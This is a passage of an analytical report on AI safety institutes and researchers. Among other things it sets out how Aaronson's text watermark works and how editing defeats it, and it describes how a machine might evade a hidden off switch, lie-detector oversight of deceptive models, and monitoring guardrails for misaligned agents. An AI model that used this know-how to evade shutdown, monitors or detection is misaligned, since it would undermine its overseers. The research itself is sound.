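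Andrew Dickson raised a serious objection to the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof covers only a mathematical description of the world, and nobody has a description of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. The objection seems right for most catastrophic harms, though proofs could still help with narrower problems, such as securing software against attackers. MIPS demonstrated the idea only on networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

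### Hinton after Google

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Since then he has given interviews and lectures, signed public statements and supported proposed laws. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his earlier work on neural networks. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who had criticised the 2020 database, gave the first lectures in a Toronto series named after Hinton, whose fame brought an audience to Steinhardt's research.

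Hinton is a co-author of at least one scholarly publication about the risks of AI. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a policy article in *Science* with Bengio as first author, urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It had about two dozen authors and reported no new experiment or theorem.

In 2025 Hinton suggested that developers should give AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, because a mother is a rare case of a more capable being letting a less capable one influence it. He did not explain how to build such an instinct or test whether a machine had it.

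He does not appear to have published any technical safety results since leaving. Of the six, he comes closest to having produced only attention, which is all he offered.

### How Aaronson's watermark works

Aaronson's best-known safety work is a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in a text that shows it came from a particular language model. He explained the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, five months after joining OpenAI. He thought most misuses of such models depend on hiding the model's involvement. His examples included students who cheat and propagandists who flood blogs with comments.

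A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server picks one at random according to these probabilities. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and changed only how the server picks:

1. A pseudorandom function combines a secret key with the last few tokens and gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
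2. The server picks the token with the highest value of *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where *p* is the probability the network gave it.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates *r* for each token in it and adds up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). An unusually high total means that the text probably came from the model.

Suppose the network gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.4, the values in the second step are about 0.31 and 0.10, and the server writes "overcast". After different words the numbers might be 0.3 and 0.8, which give values of 0.13 and 0.57, so it writes "grey". Over many contexts the server writes "overcast" 60% of the time, exactly as it would if it picked at random with those probabilities, so readers without the key can't see any difference.

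The test works because the server tends to choose tokens with high numbers. In text written without the key, each token adds 1 to the total on average. In watermarked text, a token with a probability of one half adds 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of a quarter adds about 2.1. A token that was certain adds only 1 on average, because the server had no other token to choose.

If every token in a 400-token watermarked passage was a choice between two equally likely options, the expected total is 600, compared with 400 for ordinary text. The total for ordinary text usually varies by about 20, so the difference is unmistakable. But if only 40 of the tokens were such choices and the rest were certain, the expected total would be 420, which ordinary text often reaches. This is why all watermarks of this type work badly on mathematics and lists of facts.

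The tester needs neither the user's prompt nor the network's probabilities. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a later discussion on his blog, Aaronson called testing without them the main technical problem that his scheme solved. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search the archive, but he worried that the results might reveal how other people had used the model.

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of the watermark. According to Aaronson's lecture, a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal, and the watermark survived a few changed words or reordered sentences. Paraphrasing the text with another AI system removed it.

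### From a shelved prototype to a legal requirement

OpenAI never deployed the watermark prototype. Aaronson says its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor without a watermark. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation of the company's own surveys. In one, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one, but in another, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

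The company gave different reasons. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the method as highly accurate but easy to defeat by translating the text or rewording it with another model. OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said OpenAI was also wary of offering a public detector, because attackers could use it to keep editing a text until it passed.

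These problems were real, but they probably weren't the deciding factor. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark with much the same weaknesses, after the European Union had begun requiring companies to mark AI-generated text. The law also applied to OpenAI's competitors, so customers had less reason to switch.

By then, Aaronson's idea had spread. Google DeepMind had put a similar watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models. SynthID-Text runs a small tournament among candidate tokens and decides each match with secret pseudorandom scores. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and traced this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, uses Aaronson's way of picking tokens, with several secret keys. It reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked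 texts with one false alarm per thousand.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, as a combination of Aaronson's scheme and a rival one that divides the vocabulary into groups and favours some of them. textGrain deals with a drawback of Aaronson's method, which is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer because the key and the preceding words completely determine the next token.

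*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper article by 樊 (2026), illustrates the difference with an example from the first author on OpenAI's technical report. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". textGrain makes "warm" 70% likely with half the possible keys and 30% likely with the other half. Averaged over all keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50%, but the choice remains partly random even when the key is fixed.

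That freedom makes the watermark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that the basic form of textGrain needs more of the original text to survive editing than Aaronson's scheme does. Their result describes how the limits change as texts get longer, so it gives only rough sizes. For a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely next token usually has a probability of about 90%, it suggests that a tester could find Aaronson's watermark if about 3% of the tokens survived, but would need about 10% for textGrain. They also built another method that keeps some randomness and can be detected where textGrain can't, so the loss comes from textGrain's particular design.

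In practice, editing a text seriously weakens watermark detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages about psychology when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. In a separate test of 400-token texts, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

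Aaronson never published a paper on his scheme. When he sat down to write one, he felt the field had already absorbed the idea and moved past it. A count of publications would therefore leave out the work that developers most clearly took up. Working inside a company helped him get a prototype quickly, but it also let the company shelve it.

The watermark has limited relevance to catastrophic AI risk. It may catch careless cheats and some propaganda, but someone planning serious harm could paraphrase the text with a model that has no watermark. Colleagues have made this point to Aaronson, who has replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether people can mark an AI system so that its outputs always remain recognisable. Researchers are now trying to put the watermark in a text's ideas instead of its words, so that it would survive translation.

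### Theory in Austin

Aaronson's group at the University of Texas works on more abstract questions. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, he admitted that after several years he had no systematic answer to what theoretical computer science can do for alignment, but he had a collection of separate problems where it might help.

The group's main result so far concerns a question from Paul Christiano. Suppose a network with random settings reads 20 binary digits and produces 10 numbers, and 10 negative numbers stand for disaster. Each input then has about one chance in 1,024 of causing disaster. There are about a million possible inputs, so roughly a thousand should be disastrous, and a network with none would be a remarkable coincidence. Christiano conjectured that such cases always have a reason, which someone could write down as a short proof that others can check quickly.

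If he is right, people might be able to certify, without trying every input, that a network never does something terrible. Aaronson doubts it because he suspects some networks are safe for reasons too complicated for any short proof to capture.

Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out when it makes sense to ask this question about neural networks, but did not answer it. The calculation above assumes that a random network gives unrelated answers to different inputs, but some networks give almost the same answer to every input. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, for networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the answers become unrelated only if the function applied by each artificial neuron averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test, but subtracting its average, about 0.4, makes it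 pass. This is a proper theorem, but only other theorists have an immediate use for it.

Another of his ideas is still unproven. In 2022 he proposed using cryptography to hide an off switch in a network's settings so that even the network could not find it. He relied on a result about hidden backdoors by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, but other researchers have since found technical problems with that result. He also now says that a machine might defeat a switch it can't find, for example by wrapping itself in code that ignores any shutdown command or by training a successor without the switch.

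## What became of the researchers these institutes trained?

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI partly to bring new people into AI safety, and an institute's former students can produce results for decades. In 2020 the centre had roughly 25 doctoral students, according to Russell, and a record six joined that autumn. The students attended weekly seminars, helped teach courses on AI safety and supervised interns, but thought they learned even more informally, for example by mentoring one another.

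Five CHAI students appear to have finished doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, not the six that Russell (2022) counted in *CHAI Progress Report*. The report's list of places that hired the six includes Oregon State University, which had hired Karthika Mohan. But Mohan had been a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, as CHAI (2021) had announced, and her doctorate was from UCLA.

### Where they work now

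In 2020 Russell named four people whom CHAI had helped to train and who seemed likely to make substantial contributions to alignment: Dorsa Sadigh, Jaime Fisac, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah. His 2023 report listed four recent graduates, Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy. The table gives the posts of these eight and ten other former doctoral students. Most of the posts are taken from CHAI's *Our People* page as of September 2026.

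In the table, current work counts as safety research if its main purpose is to find, measure or reduce harm from advanced AI. This is judged from descriptions of each person's job or research. A job title alone is not enough, so some cases are unclear. Work on robots that are safe around people, or on the social effects of today's algorithms, is borderline. "Support" means organising or training safety researchers.

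| Person | Role | Employer | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Professor | Stanford | Borderline (robots) |
| Jaime Fisac | Professor | Princeton | Borderline (robots) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Professor | MIT | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | Head of AGI Safety and Alignment | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Adam Gleave | Co-founder and chief executive | FAR.AI | Yes |
| Michael Dennis | Researcher | Google DeepMind | No (automatic design of training environments) |
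| Paria Rashidinejad | Postdoctoral fellow | UC Berkeley | Unclear |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Professor (in 2023) | Carnegie Mellon | Borderline (robots) |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director | Center for AI Safety | Yes |
| Smitha Milli | Research scientist | Meta | Borderline (social media algorithms) |
| Lawrence Chan | Technical staff | METR, which evaluates AI models | Yes |
| Scott Emmons | Research scientist | Google DeepMind | Yes |
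| Sam Toyer | Technical staff, model safety | OpenAI | Yes |
| Olivia Watkins | Technical staff | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Daniel Filan | Research manager | MATS | Support |
| Vael Gates | Head of community | FAR.AI | Support |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Chief executive | Hortus AI | Unclear |
| Thanard Kurutach | Research scientist | Cruise | No (self-driving cars) |

Seven of the 18 clearly do safety research, or 13 if you count the borderline and support cases. Either figure is high for a computer science department, but CHAI chose whom to list and may have lost touch with people who left the field.

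Some entries are also out of date. Hadfield-Menell's still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming, and Kurutach's listed employer, Cruise, lost its robotaxi funding in 2024. The table is most reliable for Shah and Gleave, whose jobs other recent sources confirm.

The robotics cases show how much the count depends on the rule for including papers. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers that Sadigh had published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's research goals, and 12 of Fisac's 21. One of Sadigh's papers is about incentives to reduce congestion on roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars. Russell included it as an early study of many people interacting with many AI systems, which is a fair reason for CHAI to take an interest, but most readers would call the paper traffic research.

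Professors can also train other researchers. Erdem Bıyık earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Russell and Anca Dragan, another CHAI professor. He then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a doctorate at CHAI in 2024.

Interns also produced some of the results. Andrew Garber was an intern when he worked on the off-switch game in which the human and the machine know different things. Eric Michaud interned at CHAI under Gleave before he led the project in Max Tegmark's group that turned small neural networks into Python code.

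### Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind

Shah began his doctorate in 2014, working on programming languages, and moved to CHAI in 2017. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), he and his colleagues showed that a machine can learn something about what people want without watching them act. For example, if a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably taken care not to knock it over.

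He also started the Alignment Newsletter, which was useful to a small field. By 2020 its team of 12 had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers, and it had more than 1,700 subscribers.

Shah then joined DeepMind. He was first author of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward it correctly. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards by following an expert that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points. This problem differs from the one CHAI had concentrated on, which was designers giving systems the wrong objective.

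By December 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Shah was running the company's work on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He had also worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine scores from many benchmarks into one measure of AI capability, which showed steady progress since 2020.

Shah told Wiblin that his team now mainly needed people who would build obvious safety measures into DeepMind's models, rather than people who wanted to write a "cool research paper". The team's publications therefore show only part of its work. He also said DeepMind had a safety team well before he arrived, so another researcher might have done much of the same work if he had gone elsewhere.

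### Adam Gleave and FAR.AI

Gleave helped create new jobs instead of taking an existing one, co-founding FAR.AI in 2022 before he finished his doctorate. He studied under Russell from 2017 to 2023 and, according to his staff profile (*Adam Gleave*), also worked at Google DeepMind with two prominent alignment researchers, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving.

Gleave was joint lead author of the attack on Go programs. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but their program still lost to human amateurs.

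Gleave has more recently studied the deception that training on human ratings can encourage. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), which Gleave co-wrote, used an automatic lie detector to send suspicious answers to more reliable but more expensive reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

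That trend is encouraging, because many safety problems get harder as models grow. But the method worked badly when the detector's training data differed in kind from the model's. Developers would often face this problem, since they can't anticipate every subject on which a model might deceive people.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports funding commitments from 2025 that were about as large as LawZero's starting funds. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and support at least 20 fellows a year. It also runs workshops, and nearly 200 people attended one in July 2026, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Besides Gates, FAR.AI's staff includes a former CHAI intern, Chris Cundy, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*.

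FAR.AI's main donors include Coefficient Giving, which funded CHAI under its former name, Open Philanthropy, so not all of this support is independent evidence that CHAI trained Gleave well. The research is better evidence because other people can test it.

CHAI may have helped Shah and Gleave become safety researchers, but both have since moved away from assistance games, CHAI's own theory.

### What the workshop survey can show

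CHAI also tried to influence people who never studied or worked there. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. The last increase is hard to interpret because the pandemic had moved the event online, where people could attend without travelling.

Russell reported that a little over 50% of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result of the workshop. If everyone answered, that would be more than 75 people. This is good evidence that many participants found the workshop useful, but weak evidence of how much it changed their work, because participants decided what counted as "significant" and CHAI was asking about its own event.

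It also had no comparison group. Researchers often change projects, and those who accept an invitation to a safety workshop may already be looking for a new one. CHAI could have asked a similar question of people who were invited but could not come. If 35% of them had also changed their work significantly, the workshop could be credited with about 15 percentage points of the change, not 50.

The changes may not have brought many new people into the field either. CHAI chose participants largely on the recommendation of earlier participants, and most already had a strong interest in reducing extreme risks from AI. Many of the changes were therefore probably between safety topics.

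### Did CHAI train them or attract them?

Students who were already worried about AI risk had a good reason to choose Berkeley. Some of them would have become safety researchers wherever they studied, so CHAI can't take credit for everything its alumni have done since.

There is some direct evidence of this selection. By 2020 the admissions committee of Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI. Shah joined the centre only after he "became convinced of the importance of building safe, aligned AI", according to CHAI's page *Rohin Shah*. He once ran effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2016, the year CHAI opened, Filan worked on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals.

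Other students did change direction at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell arrived in 2013, three years before CHAI existed, and turned towards safety while he was there. Fisac became interested through a course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before Berkeley announced the centre. Both are good examples of professors influencing students, but CHAI's funding can't have caused what happened before it arrived.

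Sadigh's case is weaker. She began her doctorate in another professor's laboratory in 2012 and finished in 2017, so she overlapped with CHAI for about a year at most.

Alumni careers can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a centre admits 20 students, half of whom already worry about AI risk.

| Students | Number | Would work in safety without the centre | Work in safety after the centre |
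|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Not yet worried | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 13 |

An ordinary department with 20 students, none of them worried beforehand, would produce two safety researchers at the same rate of one in ten. The centre added four researchers, though someone comparing it with the department might credit it with 11. The other seven are due to the kind of student it attracted. The four matter, but most of them came from the group that was not worried at the start.

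This example leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A centre can make committed students much better researchers, which a headcount doesn't measure. But its graduates may take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

A fairer test would follow applicants who mentioned CHAI but studied elsewhere. If most of them also became safety researchers, CHAI probably made little difference to people's choice of field. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the applicants Berkeley admitted were probably stronger on average. Training programmes without famous founders would be another useful comparison.

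### Cambridge and LawZero

The Cambridge centre's influence on people is harder to trace, partly because much of it came through research posts and student groups rather than doctorates. A count of technical researchers would also miss people like Jess Whittlestone, who researched AI policy at Cambridge and left to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

Beth Barnes co-founded a student society at Cambridge that was affiliated with CSER and campaigned for future generations. She joined CHAI's first group of interns in 2017, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and later founded METR, where Chan now works. Several institutions could count her as a success, so adding up their alumni lists would exaggerate how many people they trained.

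LawZero is too young to judge by what its trainees went on to do. By December 2026, even its first recruits had been there for only about 18 months, much less time than a doctorate takes. Most of its senior researchers had trained elsewhere. Three people who co-wrote the Scientist AI proposal had passed through CHAI, Michael Cohen as a postdoctoral researcher and Sören Mindermann and Oliver Richardson as interns. Their work on the proposal resulted from earlier training, some of it at CHAI, and it will be several years before anyone can say the same of people who started at LawZero.

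## Did the companies building frontier models use the results?

An institute's research can reach a frontier company in three ways. The company can adopt a method, in which case it should credit the institute in its papers or code. It can hire someone from the institute, which matters only if that person has the authority to change how the company builds models and uses it to apply the institute's findings. Or it can do something that resembles what the institute proposed. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because people working on the same problem often reach the same answer, so someone who knows where the company got the idea would need to confirm the connection.

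Scott Aaronson's watermark counts as an adopted method because Anthropic traced the family of methods it uses to his 2022 proposal. People sometimes claim much more for CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre, saying that both RLHF and Anthropic's "constitutional" training descend from its work. That would mean most of today's chatbots draw on CHAI's research. The references in the three papers that established these methods are a good way to check this.

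### What the founding papers cite

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern form of RLHF. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network to predict a reward from the answers, while the robot or game player learned to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of one person's feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

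Christiano and colleagues said that their basic approach was the same as in two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of getting feedback from people closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. All three papers are older than CHAI and assistance games. Their stated contribution was making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. They also wrote that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games, with a human who can do nothing except state preferences. That sentence seems to support the claim about CHAI, but it is a remark about how to classify the method.

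They also cited Russell's 2000 paper with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning, but thought the method unsuitable for tasks that people can't easily demonstrate. They cited him again, alongside other writers, for the worry that machines' objectives might not match people's values. Russell therefore helped to define the problem they were working on, but he had written the paper with Ng 16 years before he founded CHAI.

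Two later papers applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human ratings of harmfulness with ratings by an AI model that applied a short list of written principles.

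| Paper | Earlier work it builds on | What it cites by Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan or Abbeel |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014); Wilson and colleagues (2012) | The assistance game, as a framework that the method fits; Russell on inverse reinforcement learning and on misaligned objectives |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues (2017) and later work that applied RLHF to text | Two papers on reinforcement learning methods that Abbeel co-wrote; none led by the other three |
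| Bai and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues (2017) and later work on language models | No paper led by any of the four |

Pieter Abbeel is a Berkeley professor on CHAI's faculty. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned the method in one of his two papers, which maximises a reward while keeping harmful behaviour rare, as something to try in future. The other paper is about making trial-and-error learning more stable, and its lead author, John Schulman, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Berkeley researchers did contribute to RLHF, but these contributions were better ways of maximising a reward. Russell founded CHAI because he thought it dangerous to build machines that maximise a fixed objective.

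References can miss informal influence, because researchers in a small field don't always cite the ideas they pick up. Ouyang and colleagues thanked Beth Barnes, a former CHAI intern, along with dozens of other people. But Bai and colleagues described each person's contribution in detail. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues, none of them a CHAI professor. They also thanked Paul Christiano for discussions.

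According to CHAI, at least one of its postdoctoral researchers, Khanh Nguyen, had worked on training text generators with human ratings before he arrived.

RLHF grew out of older research on learning from people's ratings and comparisons, and constitutional training grew out of RLHF, so neither method descends from CHAI. CHAI contributed a general theory that RLHF's inventors recognised as related to their work.

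### How training on ratings differs from an assistance game

The two approaches are also less alike than that one sentence suggests. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
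3. The language model answered new prompts, and training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The scores work like chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who will win. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e<sup>*r*₁</sup> / (e<sup>*r*₁</sup> + e<sup>*r*₂</sup>).

If 70% of contractors prefer a short answer to a question and 30% prefer a long one, the reward model learns to score the short answer about 0.85 higher. The third step trains the language model to increase this score, which pushes it towards short answers for everyone. In an assistance game, the machine could start by assigning a 70% probability to the person it was helping wanting a short answer. It would then look for signs of what she wanted and, if the answer mattered enough, ask her.

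In practice the contrast is less sharp. A language model trained with RLHF can learn to ask questions, or to detect that a user is in a hurry, if raters reward such answers. But it does so because those answers scored well in training. It has no separate estimate of what the user wants to use in deciding when a question is worth asking, and the behavior may not carry over to situations the raters never saw.

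The method also hides much of the disagreement between people. The InstructGPT contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

The 2017 version came somewhat closer to CHAI's idea. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the robot was learning, so the estimated reward kept changing. They also trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors' estimates differed most. But the robot maximised the average of those estimates, so the differences never made it more cautious.

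The 2017 robot could not choose to ask a person before acting. Its designers chose the questions and used the answers only to improve the reward estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally credible predictors score a risky action at +10, +10 and −14, and all three score a safe alternative at +1. The risky action averages 2, so the robot takes it. In an assistance game, the robot could also ask the person first. If her answer settled which predictor was right, the robot would take the risky action two times out of three and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 7. The more the predictors disagree, the more there is to gain by asking.

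Constitutional training is even further from an assistance game. Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers using 16 such principles, and its choices trained a reward model for harmlessness, while human ratings still covered helpfulness. The researchers admitted they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. The designers therefore write down much of the objective in words. Under CHAI's inverse reward design, a machine would treat those words only as a clue to what the designers wanted.

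Training does preserve some of the model's uncertainty. When the model compared answers without reasoning step by step, Bai and colleagues got much better results by keeping its probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, than by recording only the answer it preferred. But the final stage of training still reduces everything to a single score to maximise.

Companies had good practical reasons to choose RLHF. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. In 2022, CHAI could not offer a competing way to train a language model because researchers could still solve only very small assistance games.

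### OpenAI's Model Spec and Russell's principles

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance for its models, looks much more like Russell's proposals than RLHF does. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling one of them, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. On this view, instructions are only a signal of what people value, though ordinarily the clearest one.

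Russell set out three principles for beneficial machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The table compares them with OpenAI's guidance.

| Russell's principle | OpenAI's guidance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences | Models should help people pursue what matters to them, within limits that OpenAI sets | Partial |
| The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are | Models should consider context and use judgement where instructions run out | Loose, since judgement need not involve keeping track of probabilities |
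| People's behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about their preferences | Instructions are usually the clearest signal, and past conversations and other context also count | Close |

The main difference is who has authority over the model. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. If a developer builds a cooking assistant that must discuss only recipes, the model should decline to help a user with her taxes, however much she wants it to. The basic assistance game offers no way to settle such a conflict because it includes only one human.

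OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses an earlier version of the Spec, states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not a goal models should pursue on their own. OpenAI did not want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Russell, by contrast, would give the machine the goal of satisfying human preferences and rely on its uncertainty about those preferences to make it defer to people.

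The new version of the Model Spec also has a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report. CHAI's off-switch game is also about this, but its robot defers only while it is unsure what the person wants. OpenAI tells its models to cooperate as a matter of principle, which is closer to Ryan Carey's robot that must obey a shutdown command whatever it believes. OpenAI's principle is weaker than Carey's rule, though, because training may not make a model follow it.

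In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also cited an older source for this idea, *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper led by MIRI researchers about machines that do not resist correction. They did not cite the off-switch game. The company also has a commercial interest in assistants that understand what customers mean and stop when told to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar, so OpenAI probably did not suddenly adopt Russell's views in the October revision.

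The evidence therefore shows only that OpenAI's guidance resembles Russell's principles. Russell may have made such ideas more familiar to the people who wrote the guidance, but other researchers were also promoting some of them.

Companies also publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model, and safety frameworks, which set out when they would restrict one. Both are mostly about test results and thresholds, so they are less useful than research papers for tracing ideas. A method from CHAI, LawZero or Max Tegmark's group could affect how a company trains its models without appearing in either kind of document, and a citation in a general passage about risk would show only that someone at the company knew the work.

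### People inside the companies

There is better evidence of influence through hiring, especially at Google DeepMind. In early 2024 the company put Anca Dragan in charge of a new organisation for AI safety and alignment. She had helped develop CHAI's central theory, co-writing the original papers on assistance games and the off switch. Rohin Shah, who trained at CHAI, leads the company's work on AGI safety.

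But neither appointment shows that Google DeepMind uses assistance games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's 2025 research plan, lists Shah as first author and Dragan as a co-author. It proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is better training, with AI systems helping people judge the model's answers. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access to other systems in case the training fails. This second defence is for a model that may be working against people, whereas the basic assistance game assumes that the machine's goal is to help them.

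Dragan's expertise is also broader than CHAI's theory. CHAI says her laboratory studies robots that work with and around people, and Google may have wanted her for that experience or for her ability to lead a large group. Her appointment is good evidence that Google valued someone from CHAI, but weaker evidence that it used CHAI's findings.

Job histories alone don't show who brought an idea to a company. Abbeel, of Berkeley, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, around the time its researchers were developing RLHF with DeepMind. But he is not an author of the 2017 paper, and Christiano and colleagues traced their approach to other people.

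Tegmark's research has a smaller connection to Anthropic through Samuel Marks, who worked with him on how language models represent true and false statements and later joined the company to work on alignment. Marks's expertise is clearly relevant to that job, but his move there does not show that Anthropic uses the method from their paper.

Yoshua Bengio now argues against the hiring route. In an open letter of October 2026, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he urged those who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. If many left, LawZero might recruit more easily, but fewer sympathetic people would remain inside the companies to argue for using its guardrail.

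### Has anyone adopted LawZero's guardrail?

No frontier company appears to have tested or adopted LawZero's guardrail by early December 2026. On its home page that month, LawZero listed government funding and support from the chip maker NVIDIA, but no company using its work. This is unsurprising, since LawZero did not plan to demonstrate a working product until 2027.

NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero. LawZero (2026) announced the donation in July and said it would help train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI. The donation removes one obstacle to building the system, but it does not show that NVIDIA plans to use the result.

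Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that she hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's method into their models. In June, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described LawZero's system as oversight for the agents that frontier companies deploy around the world, a role LawZero hopes it will fill.

Bengio's plan has always depended on persuading someone else to pay for the full-sized system. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he said at the launch that LawZero would first demonstrate its method, then try to convince donors, governments or AI companies to fund training on the scale of the leading models. He thought the guardrail needed that scale because it had to be at least as smart as the agent it was monitoring.

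If the guardrail is about as large as the agent and checks every action, adopting it could nearly double a company's computing costs. LawZero has also not yet shown that the guardrail would work better than a second copy of the company's own model.

But LawZero may not need the frontier companies' permission. Be Giant describes a guardrail that would watch systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on behalf of the people who use and deploy them. For example, a bank that used Claude to handle payments could send each proposed payment to the guardrail before carrying it out. This would work only for actions that pass through the bank's own software, and it would not protect anyone from what a model did inside the company that built it.

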